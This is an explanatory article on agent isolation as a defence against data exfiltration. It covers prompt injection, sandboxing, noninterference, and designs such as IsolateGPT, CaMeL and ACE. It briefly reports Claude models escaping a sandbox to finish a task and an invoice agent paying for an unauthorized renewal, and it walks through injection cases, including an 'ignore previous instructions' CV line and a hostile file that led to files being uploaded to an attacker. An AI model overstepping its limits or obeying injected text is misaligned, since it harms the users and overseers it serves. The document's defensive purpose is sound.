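# Can isolating AI agent instances prevent data exfiltration?

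## Agents, isolated instances and data exfiltration

Agent isolation is a security technique for AI systems that handle confidential data. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database query or an email sender. When a system must both read material from strangers and handle private records, developers often split the work between several instances, which are running copies of an agent, each with its own context, credentials and execution environment. The aim is to prevent data exfiltration, the transfer of protected data to someone not authorized to have it. If one instance reads a hostile web page and obeys the instructions in it, that instance should not be able to reach the customer database, which a different instance handles.

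Much of the technique for isolating agents comes from operating systems, which have kept programs apart for decades. Agents are harder to isolate because they choose their next action by reading text that anyone may have written.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The text it can take in at one time is its context window. An agent's context window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the documents the agent has opened and the results of its earlier steps. Ordinary software around the model turns part of the output into actions. The software developer Simon Willison describes the most common arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). For example, the agent's developer tells the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever the task requires searching the user's email. A program detects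 that line, extracts the search terms, runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt. One such request is a tool call, and an agent repeats the loop until the task is done. Often nobody approves the steps in between. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, six agencies from five countries describe agents as systems that reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention.

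Most useful tools require a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that the caller may use it. Credentials therefore determine what an instance can reach, and an attacker may want them more than any single document. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions the organisation authorised there. It also warns that the harness, the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, coordinates the agent's work but does not inherently isolate anything. Two instances under one harness may therefore share more than their developer expects.

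### Prompt injection

A model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in this process reliably distinguishes instructions from text the model is only meant to read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads, which causes the agent to follow that person's instructions instead of the user's.

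In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may well comply. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the input separately from the command so that the database never runs it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, because a language model has no such separation, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using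 its powers for them.

Training makes the attack harder. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark of such attacks. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text based on what failed before, the success rate was around 5–6%. The higher rate is the one to plan for if an attacker can keep sending emails for free.

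A cautious designer assumes that the model will eventually follow malicious instructions, and considers what it could do then. Isolation should therefore be defined as restricting what an instance can read, write or contact *by means outside the model*, so that the limits hold even when the model follows such instructions. Telling the model in its prompt not to reveal secrets is not isolation. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a stronger principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

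### The three conditions for a leak

A deceived agent cannot leak what it cannot read, and it cannot leak anything without a way out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the dangerous combination. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has

1. access to private data,
2. exposure to untrusted content, and
3. a way to communicate externally.

The last of these conditions covers any outward route from an instance, which security engineers call egress, including network requests, messages, files and displayed text. An agent with no email tool may still be able to load an image from a web address, and the address can carry the stolen data. A link can carry data the same way if the user clicks it. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read public issues, which any stranger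 can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that outsiders could see.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session. Meta's version of the outward route also includes changing state, such as deleting files, because the rule addresses more harms than leaks. Leaving out state changes is nearly enough for exfiltration, but a state change becomes an outward route if an outsider can observe it. Meta cautions that a system can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it.

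Splitting an agent in two is meant to keep its useful functions without letting any single instance meet all three conditions. Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise a stranger's message, which contains a hidden instruction to send the stranger the employee's password-reset emails. A single agent that can read the message, search the mailbox and send mail could carry out that instruction. In a split version that follows Willison's 2023 proposal, a "quarantined" instance reads the message and writes the summary, but it has no tools or access to other mail, so it cannot search for the emails or send them. A "privileged" instance can search and send, but it never sees the message or the summary. It handles only a label that stands for the summary, and an ordinary program displays the actual text to the employee.

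The arrangement fails for another task that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, which is replying to a stranger's email with requested information from the user's recent mail. The quarantined instance needs both the stranger's message and the private mail to draft the reply, and the system then sends the draft to the stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the quarantined model still has whatever sensitive data it was given and can encode that data in the draft without calling any tools. Neither instance meets all three conditions alone, but the system as a whole does. Checking the conditions for each instance is a reasonable first step, but the designer also has to trace how data moves between instances.

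### Four things that go by the name of isolation

Designs that isolate agents are hard to judge partly because "isolated" can refer to the text a model reads, its permissions, the machine it runs on or the network it can use. Each kind of isolation protects against different failures, and a system may have one without the others.

| Kind of isolation | What each instance has to itself | Failure it can stop | Failure it leaves open |
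|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | The text in its context window | Hostile text in one window steers another instance directly; private text from one task turns up in the next | Both instances open the same files and call the same tools |
| Separate permissions | Its tools and credentials | A deceived instance uses a tool or opens a record outside its grant | A deceived instance misuses what it is allowed to do |
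| Separate machines | Its files, memory and running processes | A deceived instance reads another's files or stored keys | Data already on the machine leaves over the network |
| Separate networks | The set of addresses it can contact | A deceived instance sends data straight to an attacker's server | Data leaves through an approved address |

"Machine" here can mean a physical computer, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), a container, or a process sandbox, which only restricts what one program can access. These vary a lot in how strongly they isolate an agent.

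The weakest sense of "isolated" is common in product documentation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". The subagent takes a task from the main conversation and returns only the result, which mainly keeps clutter out of the main context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the feature's technical documentation, says that a custom subagent starts in the main conversation's working directory and inherits all tools unless the developer lists the ones it may use. By default, a subagent may therefore be able to open the project's secrets, even though it is described as "isolated". Developers can restrict its tools and give it its own copy of the repository.

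Limits on an agent's file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without a network limit, a compromised agent can send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Without a file limit, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access. The web version of Claude Code also keeps the real credentials for the code repository outside the sandbox. A proxy (an intermediary program) outside the sandbox checks each request, including which branch of the code the agent is trying to change, before attaching the real token. An attacker who fully controls the instance can't steal the token from it, but can still send the proxy requests that pass the check.

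Even with both limits in place, data can leave by a permitted route, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which programs use to reach the company's services. An outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic's engineers write that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data left anyway. They now treat approving an address as allowing every function available there, and the repaired proxy rejects any request without the virtual machine's own session token.

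### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose too much without an attacker, which is usually called oversharing. For example, a customer might ask the email assistant for a delivery date, and the assistant might reply with a whole internal thread that includes another customer's prices. This leak requires only private data and an outward route, so a defence that only keeps hostile text away from private data would not prevent it.

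Anthropic's engineers divide the risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Oversharing is mostly a form of model misbehaviour, which covers harmful actions that no one asked for. The engineers do not expect this risk to shrink steadily as models improve. More capable models make fewer plain errors, they say, but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and the company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. OpenAI's guide gives a milder example, involving money rather than data. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised a new contract.

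Separating the instance that reads strangers' text from the instance that holds the data defends against attackers. Giving an instance fewer records, or limiting who can receive its output, works whether the agent is, in OpenAI's phrase, "mistaken or manipulated". Having a person approve messages before they are sent also helps in both cases if that person can tell what each message contains, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or stop data from leaving by another permitted route.

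### Covert channels and side channels

Some leaks use covert channels, which are routes that nobody designed to carry information but that a sender deliberately uses to do so. For example, a deceived agent can hide a password in the non-printing characters of an email it is allowed to send.

A side channel leaks information through observable behaviour, such as response time, without a cooperating sender. For example, an outsider can time an agent's replies and infer from the delays whether a particular record exists.

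Covert channels are the harder of the two to reason about for agents, because an agent ordinarily outputs free text, which can vary in countless ways. Computer scientists have long used the term "confinement problem" for the general difficulty of stopping a program from passing on data it needs for its work.

### The question

Dividing an agent into separate instances may remove the risk of exfiltration, reduce it, or move it to the connections that remain. By the strictest standard, removing the risk would require noninterference, meaning that nothing an outsider observes depends on the protected data. Reducing it would mean that fewer routes exist or that each carries less data. If the risk has only moved, the data can now leave through a message between instances, a shared tool or the user's own screen, and the developer next has to find out which.

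## Stating the isolation claim so that it can be checked

Suppose an online furniture company uses three agent instances to answer customer email. The Reader opens incoming mail and any web pages it links to, and turns each message into a short request such as "delivery date, order 5512". The Records agent looks up the answer in the customer database. A fresh copy of the Sender writes each reply. An ordinary program, the gate, sits between Records and the Sender and passes on only the fields the company permits. Each instance has its own context, credentials and virtual machine, and only Records holds the database password. The engineers conclude that the agents are isolated, so a hostile email cannot steal customer data.

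Nobody can check that conclusion as it stands, because it leaves open whether telling a customer her own delivery date counts as a leak, and whether the attacker is a stranger with an email account or someone who has taken over the company's server. Restricting the password to Records isn't enough either. Access control limits who can open a file or database but not what happens to the contents afterwards, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. It would be enough if the company gave the password only to programs that never pass data on improperly, but the company can't identify those programs.

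### What the claim has to specify

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, advised keeping a security policy, which states the requirements, separate from the description of the system. An engineer can then find that the system breaks its policy. For an isolation claim, the requirements and assumptions come to five items:

1. The protected data. Here that means customers' records and the agents' own passwords and keys.
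2. The outsiders. Here they are everyone except the support staff. Customers count as outsiders too, because an attacker can buy a chair.
3. What the attacker controls.
4. The trusted base, meaning the components that must work correctly for the claim to hold.
5. The release rule, which states what protected data may leave, to whom and for what purpose.

The third item changes the claim most, and four levels cover the usual cases.

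| The attacker controls | In the example | What the claim can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | The text of emails and web pages | That the Reader follows the company's instructions |
| One tool | The program that fetches web pages for the Reader | That the tool's description and results are honest, or that it keeps its inputs private |
| One agent | Everything the Reader outputs, and its credentials | That the Reader limits itself in any way |
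| The host | The physical machine under one or more instances | That the machine keeps those instances apart |

A designer who assumes that hostile text will eventually succeed should treat every output of the Reader as if the attacker chose it, so the first and third levels are nearly the same for the Reader. Real threat models can also fall between levels. In *PACE* (2026), a study of defences for agents that use tools, the attacker writes a tool's description as well as any untrusted text the agent reads, and adapts after seeing how each defence responds. The defender can only inspect, weaken or block calls between the agent and its tools.

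A stronger attacker leaves fewer components to trust. Some agents use information flow control, in which ordinary code labels data by sensitivity or origin and blocks flows that the labels forbid. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the guarantees for these agents usually assume that the user, the model that plans the work, and the implementations of the tools can be trusted. They therefore don't cover a malicious tool. Some systems have detailed rules for each tool instead of one uniform rule about labels, and *SPA* (2026) points out that their guarantees then depend on every rule being correct and complete.

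The furniture company's trusted base has to include the database, the virtual machines, the mail server and the gate, but it can't include the Reader. The engineers might trust Records because it receives only an order number and a question type from a fixed list, never the text of an email. If they do, they have to enforce that format in code and state the assumption.

Permissions also belong in the trusted base, and they need to cover both reading and writing. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives conditions under which a table of permissions enforces an information-flow policy. One is easy to check by hand: if one component can change a storage location that another can read, the policy must allow information to flow from the first to the second. A log folder that Records can write to and the Reader can read would violate the company's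 policy even if nobody had yet misused it.

### The table of flows

The engineers can now list every source of data against everyone who might observe it, and mark what the job needs.

| Data source | Customer who wrote in | Other correspondents | Owners of linked web pages | Support staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | Allowed | Forbidden | Required (the link's address only) | Required |
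| Linked web pages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Status and delivery date of the customer's order | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Rest of the customer's record | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Other customers' records | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Passwords and keys | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The order status and delivery date are the only protected data that a required flow sends to an outsider. The web-page column is easier to overlook, because the Reader can send data out in the address of each page it opens. This is tolerable while the Reader holds no customer records, but not if a later version of the system sends it database results.

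### Noninterference

A "Forbidden" cell needs a definition, and the strictest one is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer define it by deletion. Take everything that all users have done to a system, in order, and delete the commands issued by one group, *G*. If a second group, *H*, would see the same output with or without those commands, and this is true of every possible sequence, then *G* does not interfere with *H*. In symbols,

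view(*w*, *u*) = view(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*), for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

where view(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees after the commands *w*, and purge(*w*, *G*) is *w* with *G*'s commands removed. If *G* is the clerks who add notes to customer accounts and *H* is the outsiders, the equation requires that no outsider ever sees anything different because a clerk added a note.

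Goguen and Meseguer also define a group as isolated if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. By that definition, the Records agent is not isolated, since it accepts requests and returns answers.

The definition by deletion fits the company's database awkwardly. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, lists its unstated assumptions, among them that the system contains no sensitive information at the start and that secrets enter only through commands. The company's database was full of secrets before the first email arrived. Chong (2012) gives the more common modern version, which compares two runs:

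if *s*₁ ≈ *s*₂, then run(*s*₁) ≈ run(*s*₂).

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two starting states, run gives the state each one leads to, and ≈ means that the outsider cannot tell two states apart. To apply the definition, the engineers make two copies of the whole system and change one secret in the second, say an internal note that a customer pays late. They give both copies the same emails, web pages and clock, and the same random numbers if the model uses any, then compare what the outsider can see. A difference proves that information about the note gets out, but one matching pair of runs proves little because the definition covers every secret and every input.

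An ordinary audit log cannot replace the second run. One log is enough to show whether a run broke a rule about single runs, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". Clarkson and Schneider (2009) show in *Hyperproperties* that noninterference is different, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in others. Every reply in a log can look harmless even if the system words its replies differently for customers who pay late.

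Language models complicate the comparison because they usually generate text partly at random. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it passes a test that compares only the possible outputs. But if it picks the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three, and an outsider who can repeat the run will soon learn the bit. A language model can output almost any sentence, so engineers have to compare how often each reply occurs. This stricter standard is called probabilistic noninterference, and *PACE* uses it as a reference point without claiming to meet it.

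The result also depends on what the engineers count as visible. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. Their example is a smart card that draws its power from a terminal that may be hostile. The card's power consumption can reveal secrets, but a mathematical model of its program leaves power consumption out. At the furniture company, an outsider can certainly see the text and recipients of replies and the addresses of pages the Reader opens. If the engineers also count reply times as visible, a slower database lookup for customers with long histories would violate noninterference.

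### The release rule

Strict noninterference rules out the service the company wants to provide, because the reply should change when the delivery date in the database changes. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of ways to specify deliberate releases, gives other examples, such as a program that publishes an average salary. Even a password checker reveals something when it rejects a guess, because the person guessing can rule out that password.

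Rearranging the agents doesn't remove the difficulty. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems in which an agent that touched sensitive data was permanently labelled sensitive. The simulations used random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and no language model. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents and using more agents each reduced the share of calls that carried the label, although more agents could mean many more connections to monitor. Even when agents communicated directly and only where the task required it, labels spread to later calls. The exact rates depend on the simulated tasks, but the furniture company would face the same problem on a smaller scale. The Sender needs the delivery date, and once it had received that date, such labels would prevent it from sending anything to the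 customer.

The claim therefore depends on the release rule. Sabelfeld and Sands sort such rules by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A rule that covers only one of these may be easy to abuse. In their example, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits asks for different ones each time and collects the whole number. The furniture company's rule could be that only the gate may release the status and delivery date of one order, only in answer to a message from the email address on that order, and only to that address. If a stranger forges the sender's address, the real customer just gets an unexpected email. Someone who has broken into the customer's mailbox will still get the date, however. The claim doesn't cover that case, which depends on how the company handles authentication.

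With the rule in place, the two-run comparison needs one more condition:

if *s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ and released(*s*₁) = released(*s*₂), then run(*s*₁) ≈ run(*s*₂).

The engineers keep the order status and delivery date the same in both copies and change everything else, including card numbers, internal notes and other customers' records. The outsider should see the same thing in both cases.

This catches leaks that a field-by-field check misses. *VERONICA* (2020), a paper on verifying programs that run in parallel, discusses a program that is allowed to reveal a person's day and month of birth but not the year. The program outputs the day only if the person was born after 2000. Anyone may see the day, but its appearance reveals that the person was born after 2000. The furniture company would have the same leak if the Sender gave delivery dates only to customers without a late-payment note. A gate that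 checks each field against the permitted list would let the date through, but changing the note while keeping the date fixed would expose the leak.

The comparison is less helpful when the release rule permits too much disclosure. Suppose the company allows the release of a scrambled customer number, and no two customers have the same scrambled number. A system that sends the original number also meets the definition, because the scrambled number already identifies the original and the definition ignores how hard it would be to unscramble. Sabelfeld and Sands show this with a similar example.

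### "No flow except these" and "at most this many bits"

One form of the claim names the permitted flows and denies all others. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of each message must go through an encryption unit, but the header goes through a bypass because the network needs to read it. Ordinary noninterference between the input side and the network side would forbid the device from transmitting anything, and permitting interference would let message bodies reach the network unencrypted. Rushby adopts a definition by Haigh and Young in which an action on the input side may affect the network side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it. In the company's case, nothing Records does may affect the Sender unless the gate acts in between.

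Such a claim specifies where data crosses, but not how much. Rushby treats the correct behaviour of the encryption unit and the bypass as a separate problem. The theorem for an agent system in *APPA* (2026) has a similar limit. It guarantees that a tool call with unmet requirements goes ahead only under a recorded ruling that covers it, but it does not limit what the model does through calls whose requirements are met.

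The other form of the claim limits how much information can get out, whatever it is about. If the gate passes one of four order statuses and one of 30 possible dates, the Sender can receive 120 different answers, which is just under 7 bits. If an attacker controls Records and the gate checks only the answer's format, Records can encode other data in false statuses and dates, and eight replies are enough to send any 16-digit number. The claim must therefore limit the number of replies as well as the information in each one. It must also count everything else the outsider can observe, and finding the true capacity of a free-text reply is much harder than counting 120 answers.

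A small number of bits can still be serious, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a named person is a customer. For the furniture company, "no flow except these" is the better main claim because it protects card numbers and internal notes completely. A limit in bits is useful as a second claim about the gate, for the case in which Records is no longer trustworthy. The main claim could read as follows:

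> An attacker who writes any number of emails and web pages, and who chooses everything the Reader outputs, learns nothing from customers' records except the status and delivery date of orders under the attacker's own email address. This claim assumes that Records, the gate, the database, the virtual machines and the mail server work correctly. It covers what replies say, who receives them, and the addresses of the pages the Reader opens, but not timing.

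An engineer could refute this claim by changing one internal note, keeping the orders the same, and finding that some reply becomes more or less frequent.

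## Designs that separate agents, and what each guarantees

The furniture company's claim depends on a gate that passes only an order's status and delivery date. Researchers have published several complete architectures that could supply such a gate. Some give each application its own model and put a mediator between them. Others have one model write the plan before any model reads hostile text. Still others label data and check the labels before the data leaves. Each design would give the company a different guarantee and require it to trust different components.

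### A separate instance for each application

When an assistant supports third-party apps, one model usually reads every app's description and results in the same context window, so any app can influence how the model uses the others. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates the apps much as a web browser separates sites. Each app runs in its own "spoke", a process with its own model instance and memory, and a central "hub" handles everything that passes between spokes.

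The hub and the spokes each contain an operator, an ordinary program that passes messages on according to fixed rules. Since the operator isn't a language model, nobody can talk it into anything. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report from cloud storage:

1. The hub's operator gives the request to the hub's planner, a language model that chooses apps by reading their descriptions.
2. With the user's permission, the operator starts a spoke for the email app and sends it the request and any stored personal data it needs.
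3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file, and its operator asks the hub for that function. The spoke does not learn which apps the user has installed.
4. The hub replies with the format for a request and the format of the answer to expect.
5. The email spoke sends its request, and the hub forwards it to the cloud-storage spoke if the user agrees.
6. The file comes back the same way, again with the user's agreement, and the user approves the finished email before it goes out.

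The operators drop any message in the wrong format. A program can check a date or a number this way, but it can't tell whether free text contains malicious instructions, so Wu and colleagues rely on the user to judge those messages. The permission dialog shows a warning if the request doesn't match the plan the hub made at the start.

Putting the Reader, Records and the Sender in separate spokes would give the company most of its gate. The Reader's request is an order number and a question type, and the answer is a status and a date, so the operators could check both automatically. But they would check only the answer's format, so the company would have to write its own rule to confirm that the answer belongs to the customer who asked. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a program could validate web addresses without involving the user. That may keep instructions out, but a well-formed address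 can carry stolen data, so the company should not accept addresses in anything from Records.

The company also needs separate spokes for reading and sending mail, even though one email app normally does both. Using a single app would put the Reader and the Sender in one spoke, and IsolateGPT does not protect an app from hostile content that the app itself reads. It only aims to stop the attack from spreading to other apps. A hostile email could therefore lead the app to misuse whatever was already in its spoke, such as replies to other customers.

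IsolateGPT's design also treats the user's request as harmless, but the company's requests arrive as emails from strangers. The company would have to use its own standing instruction ("answer questions about deliveries") as the request and treat every email as content.

### What the IsolateGPT comparison measured

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. They ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from InjecAgent, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and 20.2% succeeded against VanillaGPT. An attack on IsolateGPT could succeed only if the user gave permission. The permission dialog appeared for 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning.

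The experiment counted dialogs but did not test how people respond to them. The real success rate for this set of attacks would therefore be at most 7.6%, depending on how often tired users click through a warning. Both percentages are specific to GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably follow fewer of these instructions in either system.

Isolation also helped in a case with no attacker. A user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description included a vague request for any personal information already on record, and VanillaGPT passed on the medical history. IsolateGPT tried to share the same data but had to ask the user's permission first. When the user refused, the travel app asked for the details it was missing.

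The extra running time was under 30% for 75.73% of the queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app. Queries that used several apps took 65 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for VanillaGPT, and those that used ten or more took 127 seconds instead of 58. Every email to the furniture company involves three instances, so the company should expect closer to double the time. The researchers granted all permissions automatically, so these times leave out how long a person would take to answer. They also calculated the cost for a tenth of the queries, and it was 1.85 times VanillaGPT's.

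### Attacks on the hub

Wu and colleagues assume that the model and the machine it runs on are trustworthy, although hostile text can still deceive the model. They also assume that someone has vetted the apps' descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker control of an app's description as well as its code and output, and demonstrates three attacks on IsolateGPT.

One attack targets the planning stage. A user with two taxi apps installed asks for the fare for a trip. One app is malicious, and its description includes an instruction to leave out the other. The planner reads all the descriptions together, so it follows the instruction. The user sees one fare and doesn't know that a second app could have answered. Isolating the spokes from each other doesn't prevent this, because the attack is complete before any spoke starts.

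The other two attacks rely on what an app returns. According to Li and colleagues, the hub contains a second model that reads each app's raw output and decides what to do next. In one test, a malicious result made this model stop before calling the honest app. In another, a malicious result made it report an inflated fare for the competitor. Wu and colleagues had tested almost the same fare manipulation and found that IsolateGPT blocked it, but their malicious app tried to change how the system used the other app, whereas the later one put its instructions in the result it returned.

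None of the three attacks steals data, but they matter for exfiltration because the hub also determines which stored data an app should receive and whether the permission dialog includes a warning. Wu and colleagues consider those warnings reasonably reliable, partly because the hub works from vetted descriptions. If an attacker can write a description, that reason no longer holds, and the user might see a request for private data without a warning. This is an inference from the design, which the three attacks did not demonstrate.

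The furniture company writes its own component descriptions, so the planning attack is a minor concern. The attacks through output are more serious. If a model in the hub read the Reader's output and then chose what Records should look up, a hostile email could influence that choice. The company can avoid this by having ordinary code run the three steps in a fixed order.

### Writing the plan before reading the email

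Fixed code works for delivery questions, but a general assistant needs different steps for each request. In Willison's Dual LLM proposal, a privileged model chooses the steps without being exposed to hostile text, which only a quarantined model reads. An ordinary program, which he calls the controller, passes labels between the two models.

At the furniture company, the privileged model would tell the controller to have the Reader extract an order number. It would get back a label such as `$ORDER`, request the delivery date for `$ORDER`, and tell the Sender to mail the result. A hostile email can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model chooses the steps without seeing the email.

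The email can still supply a harmful value. Suppose a stranger emails to ask about order 5513, which belongs to someone else. The Reader correctly extracts the number, Records finds the date, and the Sender mails it to the stranger. Every step follows the plan, but the reply violates the release rule.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this problem with CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the furniture company, the program might be:

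```
message = read_email(next_unanswered)
order = extract(message, "order number")
answer = lookup_delivery(order)
send_reply(to=message.sender, text=answer)
```

The planning model writes these lines from the company's instruction alone. The `extract` step calls a quarantined model, which acts as the Reader. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line and tags every value with where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls this tag a "capability". The tag on `order` shows that it came from a stranger's email, and the tag on `answer` shows that only support staff and the customer who placed the order may receive it. Before running `send_reply`, the interpreter checks the recipient against the tag on the text. If a stranger has asked about order 5513, the tag doesn't list them as a permitted recipient, so the interpreter refuses to send the reply.

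The company has to trust the interpreter, the tags, the policy that sets what each tool may receive, the planning model and the instruction given to that model. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL cannot guarantee that private data stays secret if a user types it into the request. The furniture company can easily keep customer data out of its standing instruction, but people who use a personal assistant often put private details in their requests.

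ACE, which Li and colleagues propose as a replacement for IsolateGPT, also starts with a plan in restricted Python. Its planner receives only the user's request, not a list of the installed apps. It defines "abstract" apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A second stage then matches each abstract app to an installed one, considering every candidate separately so that one app's description can't cause another to be rejected. If several sets of apps would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges.

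In the InjecAgent benchmark's 1,054 test cases, ACE never called the attacker's app, whichever models the researchers used. This is due more to the design than to the models, because no planning model ever reads an app's output. The best combination, GPT-4o for the first stage and o3-mini for the second (both now old models), completed 75.2% of the benchmark's legitimate tasks. Most failures came from the matching stage, where ACE did not find the right app for the plan. The security result covers only calls to the attacker's apps, not whether an authorised app sends out more data than it should.

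### What a fixed plan costs

A plan written in advance can't adapt to anything unexpected the agent finds along the way. Suppose a customer writes, "The warranty letter is attached. If it covers the broken leg, please send a new one." The right steps depend on the letter, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. The plan can include a branch for each expected outcome, but the letter may contain something that no branch covers.

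Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, argue that most benchmarks hide this weakness because they describe the whole task in the user's request, so a defence loses little by ignoring whatever the agent reads later. They built a benchmark of tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, and tested eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high task success and low delay. The defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, and some refused complex tasks early.

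Stanley and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They used GPT-5 because CaMeL's success rate fell sharply with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so a better model does not necessarily make a fixed plan work better. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than either the undefended agent or their own system, Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy (GAAP), both of which used the newer model. They also cite a reported 0% success rate for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often force the agent to change its plan, but they did not run that test themselves. The furniture company could accept fixed plans for delivery questions and send warranty claims to a person.

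A GAAP plan can end by passing selected results back to the planning model, which then writes a new plan. GAAP still does worse than an undefended agent on some tasks, because it has to write instructions for later steps before the details of those steps are available. In one test, a plan instructed a quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password for a particular service. The model picked a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used that address without checking it. In another, the plan said never to repeat a checkout. The shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt, so the agent stopped. About 4% of the tasks failed for reasons like these.

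### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are one form of information flow control. In the simplest version, the label on a piece of data is the set of people who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*a* combined with *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*).

Suppose the delivery date of order 5512 may go to the customer and the support staff, while the note about late payment may go only to the staff. If a model drafts a reply with both in its context, only the staff may read the draft, and the Sender can't mail it to the customer. The rule works even if the model paraphrases the note or hides it in the choice of words, because the label depends on what was in the model's context, not on the draft's wording. The rule also blocks a harmless draft that never mentions the note. Gregory and colleagues found in their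 simulations that labels spread as agents share data, so the company should give the drafting model only the fields that the customer may see.

Li and colleagues use a more general version that covers any ordering of labels. They write *x* ⊑ *y* when data labelled *x* may flow to a place labelled *y*, and *x* ⊔ *y* for the label on a combination. A plan may pass data labelled *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to an app with clearance *f* only if

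*x*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *x*ₙ ⊑ *f*.

Everything the app returns then carries the label *f*, because the app may have mixed in any data it is cleared to see. ACE checks the whole plan against this rule before running it. For example, it rejects a plan that loads bank details and gives them to an email app cleared only for personal data. A loop might send out a variable that is empty on the first pass, load bank details into it, and send it again on the second pass, so ACE repeats the analysis of each loop until the labels stop changing.

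The rule about returned data causes a problem for the furniture company. If Records has clearance for whole customer records, everything it returns carries that label, even a delivery date alone. The email app would need the same clearance to send the date, which would also let it send the whole record. To avoid this, the company would need a separate lookup app that can read only order statuses and dates. That app would do the same job as the gate, and the company would have to trust it in the same way. ACE also depends on people to label the data sources, and its analysis won't detect a leak from an unlabeled source.

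Microsoft's FIDES (2025) tracks labels while the agent runs, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It can hide a tool's result in a labelled variable and reveal it to the planning model only if needed. At the furniture company, the Reader would extract the order number from the stranger's email, and the planning model would never process the hostile text. If the planning model did read the email, everything it produced afterwards would have to carry the email's label too.

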